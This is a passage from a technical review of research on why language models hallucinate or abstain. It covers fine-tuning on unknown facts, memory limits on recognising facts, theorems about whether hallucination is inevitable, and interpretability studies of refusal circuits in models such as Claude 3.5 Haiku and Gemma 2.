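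Trained on the mixed set, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, reached 93% accuracy on these facts within the first two epochs (passes through the data), then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Trained on known facts only, it ended at 96%. The mixed set was twice as large, so each epoch had twice as many updates, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because accuracy in the known-only run stayed stable throughout. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B ended at about 85% with the mixed set and 95% to 97% with known facts only.

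Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had known less reliably. On those that Qwen 2.5-1.5B had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, it fell from about 64% to 43%. However, removing all unknown facts also reduced accuracy on facts that the model almost never recalled. Accuracy on these started at about 15% to 17% and fell to 4% or 5% after training on known facts only, compared with 14% after training on the mixture. Training on easy facts alone may make a model worse at recalling difficult ones.

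### When a whole type of fact is unknown

The total number of unknown facts may matter less than how they are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the model about 2,000 of them through further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. The fine-tuning questions were about half of the known people, and the test questions were about the other half.

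Dang and colleagues trained the baseline model on known people for all four attributes. In each of the other runs, they replaced the people in the questions about one attribute with unknown people. The table gives the results for test questions about that attribute.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-1.5B, all known | Qwen2.5-1.5B, attribute unknown | Qwen3-8B, all known | Qwen3-8B, attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
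| Birth year | 54.9% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 15.7% |
| Death year | 60.9% | 22.5% | 86.4% | 16.5% |
| Major | 54.6% | 25.5% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
| University | 46.4% | 25.2% | 70.9% | 14.9% |

The smaller model lost an average of 56% of its baseline accuracy on the affected attribute but only 1% on the other three, for which the training set still had known examples. It lost 9% on real questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The larger model started with higher accuracy and lost more.

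Dang and colleagues then replaced only part of one attribute's examples with unknown ones, starting at 5%. In one design they kept the attribute's remaining known examples, and in the other they deleted them. With 1,000 people in each group, a 5% replacement meant 50 unknown people alongside either 950 known people or none. Accuracy declined slowly at first when the known examples stayed, but fell much faster when they were deleted, even though the 50 unknown examples were then only about 1.6% of the training set. A small group of facts can therefore do considerable harm if all of them are unknown to the model. The same experiments on real facts gave very similar results.

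However, this comparison changes two things at once, because deleting the known examples also removes practice in recalling the attribute from memory, which could account for some of the loss. But a lack of practice with birth years would not obviously explain why accuracy on the Wikidata questions also fell sharply with only a few unknown examples. A run with no examples of the attribute would help separate the two effects.

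Accuracy also fell earlier than in the other studies. Kaplan and colleagues saw it rise first, then fall as the model memorized the unknown facts. In Dang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.8% to 19.8% within one epoch, even though the model could answer only about half of the unknown training questions after three epochs. Early stopping would not have prevented this loss. The drop likely came sooner because training on a wholly unknown attribute never rewards the model for recalling what it knows, whereas half of the examples in Kaplan and colleagues' mixture did.

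### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. They measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name when it was about to write the first token of an answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where attention to names was highest. As the unknown fraction rose, accuracy and attention to the name fell together, and both fell faster when the researchers had deleted the known examples.

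This could be what happens inside the network when the model guesses blindly. A person's name doesn't help the model predict a birth year until the model has memorized that person. Until then, only the wording of the question is useful, so training can teach the model to rely on the wording more than the name. The model would then make the same mistake with people it knows. Neither group of researchers tested this connection directly, but it would explain why the same examples lead to both guessing on unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones.

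Dang and colleagues tested whether attention contributes to the errors by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. Accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions recovered substantially. But the penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.67% in a model trained entirely on known facts. It may also have slowed the learning of new facts, which would by itself reduce the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues restricted training to various parts of a network, the versions that learned fewer new facts generally forgot fewer old ones.

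The errors also spread to other tasks, and similar wording seems to matter more for this than similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on unknown people in one reasoning task and tested them on variants of it:

| Test task | Token overlap with the training task | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
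| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Changing the wording made a difference of about 11 to 12 percentage points, while changing the meaning made a difference of one or two.

### Which explanation fits

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the errors to interference instead. On their account, a model stores facts about entities with similar names in similar internal representations, so learning a new fact disturbs the old ones nearby. They compare this explanation with two others, and weakened attention is a possible fourth.

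| Explanation | How unknown facts cause errors | Expected harm if the new names are random codes instead of plausible names |
|---|---|---|
| Answering habit | Every example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer without relying on its knowledge | About the same |
| Limited capacity | New facts displace old ones | About the same, rising with the number of facts |
| Weakened attention | The model relies on the wording of the question instead of the name | Similar, if the wording is the same |
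| Interference | New facts disturb the representations of similar names | Much less |

Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places, using the same question template throughout and varying only the type of name. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After it learned a million facts with plausible names, its accuracy on real places it had known was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random codes, the drop was at most about 4 points, regardless of how many facts it was taught.

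The experiment also used names that were partly plausible and partly random. After 10,000 facts, the fall was 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two intermediate kinds, and 10.3 for fully plausible names. The fall was larger for the kinds of names that the model represented as more similar to real cities before fine-tuning. Replacing the answers, which were countries, with invented names or codes made little difference, so the fall depended mainly on the place names.

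Kaplan and colleagues use a simple model of memory to explain this. Each subject x has a key vector k_x, and each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. Learning that subject j has answer a changes the score of answer y for another subject h by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. If the two keys are at right angles, the last factor is zero and the old fact is safe. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar keys, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when some wrong country overtakes Italy. The risk rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one, and it falls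 with the model's original confidence.

The ordering fits the data, but the sizes do not if the measured similarities are used directly in the formula. At the last layer, random codes had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them give a product of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 plausible names, the product cannot exceed 10,000, since similarity is at most 1. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the codes, but the experiment found less. This may be because all representations in a language model share a component that raises every similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and claim only that it predicts the ordering.

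The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity but weaker evidence against an answering habit, because the prefix "Loc_" identifies the new facts. A network could learn to guess only when it sees that prefix and treat ordinary names as before. The partly random names reduce this worry but do not remove it, because the more random a name is, the easier it is to recognize. The test questions are also about places the model already knew at least in part, whereas Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is about unfamiliar inputs. A model could keep all its old facts and still invent answers about places that never appeared in its training.

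Accuracy on known facts can fall without any change in the attention layers' parameters. When Kaplan and colleagues froze those layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, accuracy fell to 78.2%, compared with 78.0% in full training. Attention to names could still fall, because changing the feed-forward layers changes the inputs to the attention layers. Dang and colleagues showed that the wording of a question affects how errors spread, and Kaplan and colleagues showed that names also affect it when the wording is fixed. An experiment that varied names and wording independently would show how much each contributes.

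### Remedies and their relation to abstention

Dang and colleagues' remedy, **KnownPatch**, places a small number of known facts at the end of training. They tested it in a severe case where all the earlier examples were unknown, and compared it with training on the same examples in random order. When known facts made up the final 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as one trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on the Wikidata questions. Even 5% gave much better results than random order. The method also helped with attributes missing from the final portion, which suggests that it does more than refresh particular facts.

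Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one epoch and save a frozen copy. They then train it on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This limited the fall in accuracy on known facts to about 2 points instead of 15. The model still answered 93.4% of the new facts correctly, compared with 94.6% after ordinary training.

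If a team does not need the model to learn new facts, it can train only the attention layers. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, this kept accuracy on other known facts at 93.1%, while the model learned just 1% of the unknown ones. But according to one of the paper's appendices, freezing everything outside the attention layers is not restrictive enough, so the result may not hold for every model. Both remedies, self-distillation and attention-only training, also worked on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, though the effect was smaller. On a test of only 229 questions, ordinary training reduced accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9.

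These remedies protect the model's existing knowledge, but their training data contain no abstentions, so they don't teach it to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar subjects. In a small experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and changed the targets for that half to "I don't know", which moved those examples from w to u without changing the questions. The model then declined to answer many test questions, and its accuracy on the rest was higher and no longer fell with longer training.

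## Memory limits that no mixture removes

A model that should abstain on unknown facts has to recognize the facts it has learned. The wording of a question doesn't show whether it is about a real book, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, or an invented one, such as *Starlight Reverie*, so the model must store something about every real title. If it stores too little per title, it will accept some invented titles as real. No choice of u can prevent this without also making the model reject real titles.

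### The memory cost of recognizing a fact

Computer scientists study this problem as approximate membership testing. A membership tester stores a set of items and checks whether a given item belongs to it. Bloom filters, a common type, never miss a stored item but wrongly accept some of the others. The fraction they wrongly accept, ε, is called the false-positive rate.

A counting argument gives the minimum memory. Suppose n of M possible statements are facts, and n is far smaller than M. Identifying the facts exactly takes about n · log₂(M/n) bits, plus a small constant per fact. A tester that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the rest narrows the M statements down to about εM. Picking the facts out of those would take another n · log₂(εM/n) bits, plus the same constant. The tester must therefore hold the difference, which is

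log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

A tester with a false-positive rate of 1% needs 6.6 bits of memory per fact, or about 0.8 megabytes for a million facts. Each halving of the rate adds one bit per fact. These amounts don't depend on M, the number of possible statements. But if the tester must never accept a non-fact, the memory it needs per fact grows without limit as M grows.

A tester can save memory by rejecting some of the facts. If it rejects a fraction a of them, the minimum number of bits per fact is

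(1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/ε) + a · log₂(a/(1 − ε))

| Facts rejected | 10% of non-facts accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 10% | 2.5 bits | 5.5 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 50% | 0.7 bits | 2.3 bits | 4.0 bits |

In a language model, accepting a non-fact leads to hallucination and rejecting a fact leads to over-refusal. With 3.3 bits of memory per fact, a model could accept every fact along with 10% of non-facts, or it could accept only 1% of non-facts by rejecting about 36% of the facts.

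### The theorem for confidence scores

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* extends this result to models that give each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the facts are a random subset of the possible statements, so that no fact follows from any other. It treats every statement outside the subset as false, and it applies in the limit where facts are numerous but make up a vanishing fraction of all statements. Let P be the distribution of scores on facts and Q the distribution on non-facts. The minimum memory is then

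bits per fact = min KL(P‖Q)

where the minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within the chosen limits. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over scores x drawn from P. It is large when facts receive scores that non-facts rarely receive. The formula with a and ε is the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1.

Language models usually train on log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The paper proves that a model with little memory uses it best by giving every fact the same high score x\*, even though a fraction q of the non-facts then also receives exactly x\*. All other non-facts receive 0, and the model doesn't give intermediate scores to everything it is unsure of. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so a model with 2 bits per fact confuses a quarter of the non-facts with facts. No threshold on the score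 can separate these non-facts from the facts.

The undefined share affects x\* but not q. With the memory held fixed, minimizing the average loss over a mixture with undefined share u gives

x\* = (1 − u) / ((1 − u) + uq)

This is Bayes' rule again, since x\* is the proportion of real facts among all the training examples that receive the high score.

| u | Score of facts and confused non-facts (2 bits per fact) | Non-facts with that score |
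|---|---|---|
| 11% | 97% | 25% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |

A model that answers whenever its score exceeds 50% would hallucinate on a quarter of the non-facts when u, the share of undefined examples in training, is below 80%. When u is above 80%, it would abstain on everything, including the facts.

### Tests on small and pretrained networks

The paper tested the theorem on two-layer transformers trained to recognize 15,145 random strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.58, 1 and 2.18 per string. Every batch contained all the strings and an equal number of fresh non-members, and training lasted 30,000 epochs. A weight λ set how much the loss on facts counted relative to the loss on non-facts. This weighting has the same ideal solution as a mixture with an undefined share of u = 1/(λ + 1), so the tested weights of 0.25, 1, 4 and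 8 correspond to undefined shares of 80%, 50%, 20% and 11%.

As predicted, the networks' scores for facts and non-facts overlapped. Most non-facts scored near 0, but a visible group scored as high as the facts. For the losses the networks reached, their score distributions carried only about 12% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum. The match with the theory was weaker at low λ, where the scores of facts and non-facts both spread out instead of gathering at one point.

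As λ rose, the networks recognized more of the facts, but the number of high-scoring non-facts rose sharply. The networks also stored less information per fact at every size, which the table for fixed memory does not capture. In one set of runs, the losses implied at least 1.61 bits per fact at λ = 1 and at least 1.31 bits at λ = 4. As the equivalent u fell from 50% to 20%, the confused group grew from about 33% to 40% of the non-facts, according to the formula for q.

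This is probably because a network needs no memory to give everything a high score, and doing so keeps the loss low when facts dominate it. The paper therefore recommends emphasizing the rejection of non-facts in training. But the stored information must fall again as u approaches 100%, because a network also needs no memory to reject everything.

In a further test, the predicted pattern persisted when facts made up 0.3%, 3% and 30% of all possible strings, although at 30% the networks used 40% to 45% more information than the minimum. The paper describes the main collection as all strings of 15 letters but gives the proportion of facts as about 0.3%, which would imply a far smaller collection.

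Pretraining mainly made learning faster and made little difference to the trade-off. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model, to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They built the false ISBNs with real prefixes and valid check digits. All 12 runs used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, and the real ISBNs had no visible advantage.

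### Why a large model can run short of memory

The small networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with billions of parameters, the memory available for a particular set of facts can be much smaller than that rate suggests. The fine-tuning runs used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, and stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. One ISBN run reached 3.44 bits per fact. With that much memory, even an ideal tester would mistake about 9% of the false numbers for real ones.

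Facts also share a model's limited capacity with everything else it learns. Grammar and reasoning patterns recur throughout the training data, so learning them reduces the loss more than learning an obscure birthday. The paper cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on invented people who appeared four times in its training data, and gave fluent but false profiles for the others.

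*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this competition formally. It divides what a model retains into general rules, isolated facts that no rule implies, and incidental information about which examples were in the training set. All three share the same limited memory, so a model can learn the rules accurately, perform equally well on training and test data, and still lack the memory to recognize isolated facts. In the paper's experiments, adding facts that follow from rules did not necessarily help a model separate isolated facts from non-facts, though the competition was weaker in larger models.

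The same paper also proves, for a simplified statistical model, that high recall of both isolated facts and facts that follow from rules brings false positives, even under the best mixture of the two in the training data. Because the proof concerns that mixture, it is not a direct result about u, the share of undefined examples.

### A bound from classifying statements

The membership theorem applies even if training included every fact. Kalai and colleagues derived a different bound, which concerns what a model can learn from its data in the first place. They compare generating text with the task of classifying a statement as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. A language model can act as the classifier by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability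 above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of misclassification. In one kind, the model labels an error as valid. That error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. In the other kind, the model labels a valid statement as an error. A calibrated model gives the low-probability statements about as much total probability as the training data do. The valid ones among them can receive at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so most of the rest must go to errors.

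The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their actual frequency in training. Standard pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss.

The bound counts "I don't know" as a valid response. A model that always abstains therefore makes no errors, but its miscalibration δ equals the fraction of training responses that are answers. It satisfies the bound only by being badly calibrated, unless nearly all training responses are abstentions.

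Abstentions in the data also affect a second version of the bound, for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. Here the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus δ and two correction terms. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by the total number of training examples, including abstentions. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the error rate is at least about 19% minus δ. If half of the examples were abstentions and the singleton rate were 10%, the minimum would be about 9% minus δ. These are errors as a fraction of all responses, so they are not directly comparable with a hallucination rate on undefined inputs.

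Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Their counterexample for other systems is a database that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system is possible, but it has to store its list accurately, and the membership theorem shows that this takes a lot of memory.

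### Hallucinations that appear together with knowledge

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed when confident errors arise during training, in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. It then stopped improving for a period before it learned facts about individuals. This period grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

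For a person who never appears in training, the best prediction is the overall distribution of values. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, its predictions for unseen people moved away from that distribution and became overconfident. It was still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so its confidence partly distinguished the two groups. The training data had no abstentions and nothing that penalized confidence about unseen people, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overconfidence a higher u would remove.

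Fine-tuning on new people also collapsed the model's performance on the original people within the first few hundred steps, while it learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. The model's attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a small network without attention layers reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse mainly to new facts corrupting those already stored in the feed-forward layers, not to disrupted attention. Kaplan and colleagues reached a similar explanation, interference between stored facts, from separate experiments with invented place names.

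### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a stronger claim that does not depend on memory. They list all the models in some collection, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question i as something different from the answers of the first i models. Every listed model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions, however it was trained. This is a worst case, because the correct answers are defined to differ from the models' answers. The proof also allows only one correct output per question, so abstaining counts as an error unless it happens to be that output.

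Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of this result but prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Their result holds for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, if the training examples are correct and there are enough of them.

The two claims are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter an error less than once per million questions.

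Suzuki and colleagues prove their claim with a program that stores every training example in a dictionary and returns an empty string for any other question. If 99.6% of questions have at most ten characters from a 27-character alphabet, then by their formula the program needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ examples to keep the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. They show that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in required data without assumptions about the structure of language, but they do not suggest that practical models need so much.

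The dictionary also grows with the data, so the proof does not conflict with the membership theorem, which fixes the memory per fact. An empty string is not a substantive answer, so the program would never hallucinate under the definition of hallucination rate used to compare mixtures. All its errors would be needless abstentions.

The membership theorem is more informative than either of these results for choosing a training mixture, because it concerns average errors under limited memory. Its main weakness is that it assumes facts have no pattern, while real names and dates have some. Nobody has measured how many bits a large commercial model uses to recognize each fact.

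### The part of the rate that the mixture can move

The memory limit applies only to undefined inputs that a model must recognize by remembering facts. A model can notice that a question omits a dog's weight without storing anything about that dog. Suppose a test has 600 questions with missing details and 400 about invented novels, and that the model has 3 bits of memory per real title. A suitable training mixture could in principle eliminate hallucinations on the first 600. On the other 400, a model that accepts every real title would still hallucinate at least 50 times (12.5%), which is at least 5% of the whole test.

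Raising u can lower that 5% in two ways. First, it can make the model more cautious about titles in general. If the model rejected 10% of the real novels, the minimum on the invented ones would fall from 12.5% to about 7%, and the overall rate to 2.8%. Second, it can lead the network to use more of its capacity to tell real titles from invented ones, as it did in the small transformers. An extra bit per title would halve the minimum without reducing recall, but it would take up capacity that the network could have used for something else. Once no more capacity can be reassigned, changing u only trades hallucination against over-refusal. Improving both then requires a larger model or an external source that the model can consult, such as a library catalogue.

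## How refusal is suppressed inside the network

A network that can recognize a real title must still use that recognition to decide whether to answer or abstain. Researchers have traced parts of this step by measuring and altering the internal activity of trained models. In at least one commercial model, abstention is the default, and signs of familiarity suppress it. The model can therefore hallucinate when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question.

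### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", units that each respond to a recognizable kind of text or concept. A graph shows which features raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked its predictions by strengthening or inhibiting features in the original.

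Lindsey and colleagues give the example of Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. When the model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it outputs "pickleball". This is a sensible guess for a text predictor, since a sport usually comes next. When a user asks which sport he plays in the chat format, the model outputs an apology and does not name a sport. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

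Features for sports promote the name of a sport as the first token of the reply, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and produces an apology instead. The "can't answer" features are active by default because they receive input from features that respond to almost any prompt in the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate two other groups, one for known entities and one for known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested the circuit by changing features directly:

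| Question | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the known-answer and known-entity features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit the known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate the unknown-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate the known-answer features | An invented answer |
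| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit the known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually a refusal |

The third result was unexpected, because the unknown-name features promote refusal in the Batkin example. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. The experiments are good evidence that such a circuit exists in this model, but they do not show what fraction of its hallucinations the circuit explains.

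### A familiar name without the fact

The last two rows of the table concern a natural hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

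On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model could not name any of his papers. Recognizing the person was apparently enough to suppress the refusal.

If all the undefined examples in training are about invented people, a model can fit them by abstaining on unfamiliar names. It would not have to learn to abstain when the name is familiar and only the fact is missing.

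### Entity recognition in the base model

The recognition signal seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a model's internal state into a few directions from a large set.

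The researchers asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each direction, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

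Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. To find directions that work for all four entity types, the researchers chose those with the highest minimum score across the types. The best detectors were in the middle layers. One direction responded to the real film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented *20 Angry Men*. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the directions for unknown entities were more active and those for known entities less active, as expected.

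Ferrando and colleagues then tested the directions on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using samples of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the model's internal state raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four entity types, while adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate slightly. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were large, as in the Claude experiments, and the added vector was about twice the size of the internal state.

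The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so these results suggest that fine-tuning connected refusal to a recognition signal that already existed. The fine-tuning data did include examples that encourage refusals, according to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote. If this account is correct, the model already has a signal for which entities it knows, and undefined examples mainly have to teach it to abstain when that signal indicates that an entity is unknown. This may take relatively few examples.

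The same directions affect recall. Adding the known-entity direction increased attention to the name, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced it even when the entity was known. This reduction resembles the weakened attention to names that Dang and colleagues saw after training on unknown facts.

Besides the recognition signal, the chat model Gemma 2B had a direction that separated correct from wrong answers among the questions it answered, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction also responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information. So even when the model answered, its internal state contained some evidence that the answer might be wrong.

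### Detection that does not lead to refusal

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a direction perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but lowers the scores of refusal tokens. For "Capital of Norlandia?", the internal state at layer 25 predicted "Nor", the start of the invented name, with a probability of about 99%. The rest of the internal state was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detection direction, and it mainly promoted copying the name.

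The apparent conflict with the Gemma results may arise because the two studies examined different token positions and layers. Ferrando and colleagues intervened from the last token of the entity's name onward, using directions from the middle layers. The Norlandia measurement is from the last token of the prompt at a later layer. A signal could promote refusal through later layers in one place and have a different direct effect on the output in another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will abstain just because a classifier can detect "unknown" in its internal state.

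*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a late-layer direction that can start a refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. A single intervention made the first token of the reply a refusal token every time. Many of these replies did not become complete refusals, so measuring only the first token would overstate how often the models refuse. In Qwen3, only about a third became complete refusals, and the rest turned back into answers. In Gemma, 87% became complete refusals with a large intervention and 30% to 40% with a smaller one.

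The paper found no comparable feature for invented answers. They behaved like the normal answering process with a fact missing, so answering appears to be the default in these models, whereas refusal is the default in the Claude circuit. Different amounts of abstention training could explain this, but the models also differ in size, developer and the rest of their training.

### The margin and its parts

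Nguyen and colleagues examined the decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, a question is answerable if the supplied text contains the answer. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved research problems and questions about the future.

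Seventeen tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", count as the start of an abstention. Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin, written Δ(x) for an input x, is the score of the most likely answering token minus that of the most likely abstaining token. A margin of zero or more predicts an answer, and a negative margin predicts an abstention. This prediction matched the complete reply in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began as answers and then turned into abstentions.

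A transformer's design makes it possible to divide the margin among the parts of the network. Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the token scores from the final total. The margin is therefore a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ is the sum of the few terms that don't come from any component. A positive contribution pushes the network toward answering, and a negative one pushes it toward abstaining. The calculation treats the network's final rescaling step as fixed, which is a standard approximation.

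On average, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable inputs with an AUROC of 0.81. It still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable inputs, with a range from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. It also favored abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. Averaging the ten models' results by benchmark shows that the two errors are unevenly distributed:

| Benchmark | AUROC | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal rate |
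|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

The models answer too readily on KUQ and SQuAD 2.0, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, but on MuSiQue the larger problem is needless abstention. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case, with a hallucination rate of 1.6% on MuSiQue and an over-refusal rate of 74%. Its AUROC there is 0.875, so the margin ranks the questions well, but the cutoff at zero is in the wrong place. Adding a constant to every margin would correct much of the error, and in the Bayes' rule derivation, changing the undefined share u adds such a constant. For Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, the AUROC is only 0.64, so no constant could make both hallucination and over-refusal rates low.

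### How the gating method finds components

To find the components behind the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted only the gates and left the model's weights unchanged. The procedure has three phases:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable inputs and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, add pressure that pushes every gate open. If a gate stays closed, label its component "abstention-promoting".
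3. Starting again from the result of the first phase, add pressure that pushes every gate closed. If a gate stays open, label its component "commitment-promoting".

Components that follow the pressure both times are irrelevant to the decision. The researchers tested 72 to 87 candidates per model from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight of the ten runs. The resulting "commit-abstain circuit" contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The contributions of these components alone gave the margin the correct sign in 88% of cases.

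The labels are easy to misread because the method compares a component's contributions on the two kinds of input but ignores their signs. The first row below is from the paper's appendix, and the others are hypothetical.

| Average contribution on answerable inputs | Average contribution on unanswerable inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| −3 | −1 | Abstention-promoting |
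| +2 | +0.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| −1 | −4 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the first row pushes toward answering on both kinds of input. The component in the last row pushes toward abstention, most strongly where abstention is correct, but is still labeled "commitment-promoting". In general, the "commitment-promoting" components help separate the two kinds of input, and the "abstention-promoting" ones make the separation worse.

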